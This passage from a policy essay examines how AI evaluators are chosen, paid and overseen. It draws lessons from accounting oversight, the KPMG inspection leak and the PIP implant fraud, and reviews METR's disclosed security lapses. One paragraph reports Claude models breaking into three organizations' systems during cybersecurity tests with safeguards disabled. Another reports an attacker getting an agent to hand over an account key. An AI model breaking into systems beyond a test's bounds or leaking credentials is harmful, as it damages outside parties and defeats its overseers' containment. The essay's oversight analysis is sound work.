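It is hard to avoid both kinds of tie. Large contractors such as Accenture and Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for its clients, are mostly outside this social network, but they have more commercial interests to protect. A company could reduce the problem by admitting evaluators of both kinds and letting them disagree in public, which the AI Evaluator Forum also recommends.

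### Other ways to choose and pay

The Gujarat experiment and METR's position suggest that who chooses the auditor, and what happens to an auditor that reports bad news, matter just as much as who pays, which is what reformers often focus on.

| Arrangement | Who chooses? | Who pays? | What can happen after a bad report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hires an auditor | The company | The company | The company hires someone else |
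| Philanthropy | The company, by granting access | Donors | The company refuses access next time, or donors lose interest |
| Government funding | Officials | Taxpayers | Officials cut the budget or replace the auditor |
| Industry levy, company's choice | The company | All developers, through a pool | The company picks someone else |
| Industry levy, random assignment | Chance | All developers, through a pool | Very little, if the auditor was accurate |
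| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The company looks for another insurer |

The earlier example of strict and lenient auditors shows how much it can matter who chooses the auditor. Suppose four firms can audit frontier models. Three are strict and pass 5% of unsafe systems, one is lenient and passes 80%, and all four pass 95% of safe ones. If 70% of systems are safe and every company picks the lenient firm, a system that passes has a 73% chance of being safe. If auditors are assigned at random instead, the four firms together pass about 24% of unsafe systems, and the chance that a passing system is safe rises to 90%, even for readers who don't know which firm did the audit. Random assignment also stops the lenient firm from getting extra business for being lenient.

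Random assignment might not be very random with so few auditors. Conflicts of interest could rule out two of the four firms, and perhaps only one of the other two would know enough biology to test whether a system would help someone make biological weapons. A levy could pay to train more auditors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas. A neutral federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, pay them with fees from the industry, and match them with companies. Developers would no longer choose or pay their auditors directly. But the fees would be opt-in, so a company that expected a bad audit could stay out, and one that had just received one might leave. The clearinghouse would be much stronger if a law or a large customer required companies to take part.

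The proposal keeps testing in private hands partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. Political pressure could also affect a federal clearinghouse, although officials would have few opportunities for favoritism if they chose auditors at random.

Direct government funding has a similar weakness. Officials, rather than the company, choose the auditor, and they may want the country's AI companies to do well or may dislike one of them. Britain's institute has published findings that embarrassed leading developers, while its American counterpart has stopped publishing safety reports. A budget fixed for several years would at least make it harder for the government to punish a tester for one report.

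Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. Rivals would search eagerly for faults, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate them and to copy what they saw.

An insurer has a more direct interest in the truth, because it loses money if it charges too little to cover a dangerous system. But insurance can't easily get auditing started, because insurers need outside assessments first. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risks, and that licensed verifiers would give them one. They support the FRONTIER Act because it would create a market for such verifiers. If companies can choose freely among them, a license may not be enough to keep verifiers honest, since Gujarat's auditors were also certified.

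Insurers would also care only about losses they might have to pay for. A policy that covers damage up to $1 billion gives the insurer no financial reason to distinguish between an accident that costs $2 billion and one that costs $200 billion. An insurer that has paid for a good audit would rather keep it from competing insurers. Outsiders who saw a company's premium double could guess that the auditor had found something serious, but they wouldn't know what it was.

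## Who audits the auditors?

Gujarat's pollution auditors were all certified, but nobody knew how many of their readings were false until researchers had other people repeat the measurements. AI audits get very little checking like this. Anyone can look up who funds METR, but there is no public count of how often METR, Accenture or any other evaluator has reached a wrong conclusion. In financial auditing, by contrast, an American oversight board has inspected auditors' work for more than 20 years.

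### The accounting board

Until 2002 the big American accounting firms mostly policed one another through peer reviews. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time that Andersen's client Enron collapsed. Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that Enron paid Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and that Andersen feared losing a very lucrative client.

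Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Any firm that audits a company listed in the US must register with the board. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and the others at least every three years. Inspectors read the files on the riskiest parts of selected audits, without redoing the whole audit, to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

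The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing or cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest fine until then, because hundreds of staff had cheated on training exams and the firm had misled investigators about it.

The board's inspectors still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the financial audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. These rates probably overstate the problem, since the board picks many audits because they look risky, and an auditor with too little evidence may still have been right about the accounts. But AI auditors lack the detailed standards and decades of practice that financial auditors have, so they are unlikely to do better.

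Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the board inspected did better work than the mostly foreign auditors it could not inspect. The comparison is only suggestive, because countries that kept the inspectors out may differ in other ways.

The board publishes how many deficient audits it found at each firm and what was wrong with them, without naming the clients, so an investor can learn that a firm audited a bank poorly but not which bank. The law gives more protection to criticism of a firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its staff. The board must keep this criticism secret for 12 months, and it stays secret permanently if the firm fixes the fault to the board's satisfaction in that time.

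This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but the public learns of a firm's bad habits only if the firm fails to correct them, and even then the news comes late. The board's criticism of Deloitte's quality controls in a May 2008 report became public in October 2011. An AI version of the rule could keep the one-year grace period but have the board publish that it had raised a criticism and, later, whether the firm had dealt with it. Neither disclosure would reveal anything about an AI company's technology.

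### How KPMG got the inspection list

An inspection is only informative if the firm doesn't know which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG had been doing worse in inspections than its main competitors, and in 2015 it hired an employee of the board that inspected it, who brought confidential inspection plans. Over the next two years, other board employees, including one who hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on more. Senior KPMG staff used the plans to go back over audit files before the inspectors read them.

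The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner was told that one of her audits was on the list and reported it. KPMG dismissed the people involved and in 2019 paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the scheme and over cheating on training exams.

Neither the board nor the SEC discovered the leak. AI auditing faces a similar risk, because people frequently move between evaluators and developers, and a list of upcoming tests would be as useful to a developer as the leaked list was to KPMG. A board for AI auditors could reduce the risk by waiting until the last moment to choose which audits to review, and by barring its inspectors, for a year or two after they leave, from working for firms they inspected.

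### A certified factory

Other industries oversee auditors and certifiers through accreditation, in which an official body confirms that they are competent and impartial. In the EU, governments designate private firms to certify many medical devices. TÜV Rheinland, a German firm with this designation, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker that had chosen and paid it.

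For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud at the factory in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to check the quality system, not the implants. The EU's highest court partly agreed in 2017, ruling that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. A Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. EU rules now require certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

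Accreditation did not protect these patients because it established that the certifier was competent at a procedure, and the procedure was easy to cheat. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages its AI work could be in the same position as PIP. Accrediting more AI certifiers would not help unless they also had to inspect the product without warning.

### AI's auditors in 2022

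The first broad study of the people who audit AI systems was *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. They listed 438 people and 189 organizations whose work involved or was directly relevant to algorithmic audits. They then collected 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leading figures in the field.

Auditors had no common definition of an audit and no widely used standards, so outsiders could hardly verify a claim that somebody had audited a product. The study made six recommendations:

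1. Require companies to have independent audits against clearly defined standards.
2. Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
3. Require companies to disclose key findings so that other experts can review them.
4. Take real-world harm into account, partly through standard ways of reporting incidents.
5. Involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm.
6. Formally evaluate auditors, and possibly accredit them.

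There were about a third as many responses as people on the list, and auditors clearly stand to gain from compulsory audits. They have less to gain from being evaluated themselves, so any support they gave the sixth recommendation is more persuasive.

Legislators have since taken up parts of the first recommendation, but there has been less progress on the sixth. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which draws on this study and later ones, still describes auditors as lacking shared standards, tools and protections. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (July 2026), Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says she helps her clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". That may be unavoidable for a new kind of product, but it means the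 company being evaluated helps set the standard its product is judged by.

### Four proposals

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent board to write and update the standards for AI audits. They think fixed standards go out of date too quickly, because a product like ChatGPT can get a new underlying model and new abilities within a year. Developers, auditors, governments and the public would take part. The standards would cover how a company trains and monitors its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, which inspectors also check in aviation and nuclear power.

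They don't want the industry to do this alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has set out its members' practices for third-party assessments. In September 2026, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body. A board would probably write poor standards without developers, who know where the technical difficulties are, but if developers ran it, they could leave out whatever was inconvenient.

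Manheim and colleagues suggest making an auditor's confidentiality agreement public, so that readers know what the auditor might be unable to say. They also suggest that auditors report a serious fault even if the company fixes it during the audit, because a company that needed an outsider to find one fault may well have others. The accounting board's rule on quality controls does the opposite, but the same argument applies to audit firms, since a firm caught supervising its staff badly may have done many bad audits before it improved.

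Raji and colleagues want a national board closer to the accounting board. It would monitor auditors, set the scope and standards of their work and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also make companies change auditors regularly and stop auditors from selling them other services. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in other fields and found that auditors needed accreditation in every system where the audited company chose and paid them. They warn that if the company also controls the audit's scope and little happens afterward, the audit may be no better than the company checking itself.

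American states have preferred licensing. California's SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets a state agency designate auditors as "independent verification organizations". By 2028 the agency must decide what qualifies an auditor and how to suspend or remove one, and must consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Applicants propose their own tests and methods for the agency to review. Auditors may accept payment from the company they assess, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result.

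Each designated organization must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding or governance. The law doesn't require these organizations to report their mistakes. An earlier version of the law, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have created a dedicated commission to write standards for AI audits. The final law gave the work to an existing agency with many other duties.

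Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, dated December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It is separate from the forum's 2026 letter on embedded evaluators. The speakers at its launch, listed in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, came mostly from groups that evaluate AI, including METR and AVERI. AEF-1 bars people from taking part in evaluating a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and follows AEF-1, says developers may not redact its results to hide unfavorable findings.

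| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria? | Who can remove an auditor? | What does the public learn about auditors' errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accounting board | The board, with the SEC's approval | The board, subject to appeal | Deficient audits at each firm, without clients' names; faults in quality controls if the firm doesn't fix them |
| Audit standards board (Manheim and colleagues) | A board of developers, auditors, officials and the public | Regulators, if the law lets them | Mainly what outsiders can work out from audit reports and published confidentiality terms |
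| National oversight board (Raji and colleagues) | The board | The board | Depends on the board's rules |
| California's licensed verifiers | A state agency, though verifiers propose their own methods | The agency | Nothing that the law requires |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators | Nobody with legal power | Whatever the evaluator chooses to disclose |

The last column is the weakest part of all four proposals. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is cautious on this point, despite its detailed design for licensed verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation companies, would have an oversight body review some audits chosen at random, some high-stakes audits and some that had drawn credible complaints. The body would accept each audit, order corrections or declare it "materially deficient".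 A verifier with serious or repeated failures would get no new work until the body had reviewed its status.

This is a good system for catching bad auditors. But Kalkar and colleagues would release evaluators' performance information in anonymous, aggregate form, so the public might learn that a tenth of audits were deficient without learning which auditors were responsible, which a hospital choosing between two verifiers needs to know.

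### A test case from the accord

The White House accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator at each company but doesn't define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers if accreditation became the norm. Her observation about the accord is still correct, but her financial interest matters more when she suggests remedies, since strict accreditation rules could favor established firms over small research groups that understand the models better.

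Desai describes an auditor that helped design a developer's safety controls, agrees to examine only a few of them and then issues a favorable report. The accord does not rule this out, and most of the proposals would probably not prevent it.

A standards board could declare that such an audit fell short, but the developer could ignore it. California's agency could refuse to designate the auditor because of the conflict of interest, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to use a designated auditor, so the developer could hire this one anyway. AEF-1 applies only to evaluators that adopt it. The national board that Raji and colleagues propose could ban auditors from selling other services and punish the firm for breaking the ban, if the law made every AI auditor answer to the board.

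States need both to require audits and to vet the auditors, but Illinois and California will each do only one. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual audits from 2028, by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent", but its law doesn't name a body to decide who meets that description. California will have an agency to vet verifiers, but developers won't have to use them. A developer in both states could satisfy Illinois with an auditor that California had rejected, unless a court or regulator in Illinois objected.

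### When evaluators report their own failures

In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security failures of its own. Evaluators hold secrets that thieves want, including access to unreleased models and model versions without safeguards, so a company needs to know how well an evaluator protects these secrets before giving it access.

The first incident began in March. A METR researcher, who had no access to sensitive material, was running AI agents on a personal server through a largely AI-written app. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account with an AI company, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of access to public models. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing, and partly because the company had given it free access,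 so it received no bill.

In early May, hackers began a sustained campaign against METR's systems. Around the same time, a bug in one of METR's services left unpublished evaluation data exposed, including some from sensitive models that should not have been there. METR took the service down while it dealt with the attack and put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher found it and told METR. The hackers had made a passing attempt on the same service, but METR saw no sign that they had found the bug or reached any private data.

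METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal ones and set up alerts for unusual spending.

No law required this report, and parts of it are embarrassing, which makes it more believable than a general assurance that METR takes security seriously. But METR published it several months after the incidents, and the outside firm that checked the findings was METR's own paid security consultant. METR showed the text to several AI companies beforehand and made minor wording changes. Above all, readers can't compare METR with evaluators that have published nothing, which may have had no incidents or may have kept them quiet. A careful reader should probably trust METR slightly more after reading the report, even though it would rank last if evaluators were judged by their number of published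 incidents.

The public can also learn of an evaluator's mistake from the company that the evaluator works for. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. It later explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so it shared responsibility for containing them. Companies have more reason to publicize an evaluator's errors when these explain their own trouble than to publicize an evaluator's leniency.

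California's law could discourage reports like METR's, because its agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to remove a verifier. American aviation addresses a similar problem by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system. An AI oversight board could likewise treat a reported lapse more leniently than one it discovered itself.

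Security failures are also among the easier errors to admit, because it is fairly clear afterward that something went wrong. An evaluator that wrongly told the public a model was safe might never find out. It would help if evaluators kept a public list of their past conclusions and marked any that later evidence contradicted.

### Where the checking can stop

A body that oversees auditors may need oversight too, and the layers can multiply quickly. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, one body designates verifiers, another certifies the individual evaluators, and a third accredits the certifier. A fund pays for the evaluations, a public body approves the fund's budget, and an independent auditor checks its accounts. Many of these bodies don't exist yet. Some of this separation is useful, since a body that both conducted audits and judged their quality would be assessing its own work. But every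 new layer costs money, and any layer with access to company files gives thieves another target, as METR's experience shows.

The layers of oversight don't have to be perfect, which makes the problem more manageable. In the earlier example of strict and lenient auditors, about 27% of the systems that the lenient auditor passed were unsafe, compared with 2% for the strict one. If a board re-examines ten systems that each auditor passed, and recognizes an unsafe system four times out of five, it has a 91% chance of catching at least one mistake by the lenient auditor and a 16% chance of catching one by the strict auditor. A much worse board, which recognizes only one unsafe system in five, would still catch the lenient auditor 42% of the time and the strict one 4%.

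So a mediocre overseer can still tell good auditors from bad ones, and improving it would help more than adding another overseer above it. This holds only if the board's mistakes are unrelated to the auditor's. If both use the same tests, or if the board's staff all come from the firms they inspect, the board will miss what the auditor missed. Frontier auditors also do few audits. With three to re-examine instead of ten, the better board would catch the lenient auditor only about half the time, and might need years to be sure.

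The SEC oversees the accounting board. It appoints and can dismiss the board's members, and it approves the board's budget. The SEC in turn answers to Congress and the courts, so oversight of the board ultimately depends on ordinary politics, which carries risks. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, though the provision did not survive in the Senate. The political risks could be greater for an AI board. A bill before Congress would have the Commerce Department license verifiers, and the department's own AI testing center has already stopped publishing its safety reports.

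Official overseers also need critics they don't control. Raji and colleagues recall that the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition products for years without measuring how accuracy differed between racial groups. It began to do so after outsiders published the Gender Shades audit, and it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The outsiders had no authority over the institute, but they could run their own test because the products were available to them.

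Courts can also check auditors, since someone harmed by a system could sue an auditor that carelessly approved it. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would weaken this check by protecting licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, because auditors might refuse to audit frontier models if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But protection that covers gross carelessness would remove one of the few ways outsiders could force an auditor to explain its work.

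The chain of oversight can reasonably stop at a board that sees everything the auditors saw and publishes its judgment of each auditor by name. Secrecy is much harder to justify at that level than inside the company. A developer may have good reasons to hide how it trains a model, and an auditor may have to respect them, but a statement that an auditor lacked enough evidence in three of its last 12 audits reveals no secrets to a competitor or an attacker. Journalists, courts and legislators could then watch the board without seeing the secrets. They could ask why the board had never found fault with an audit firm when systems the firm approved kept failing, or why the board had stopped publishing.
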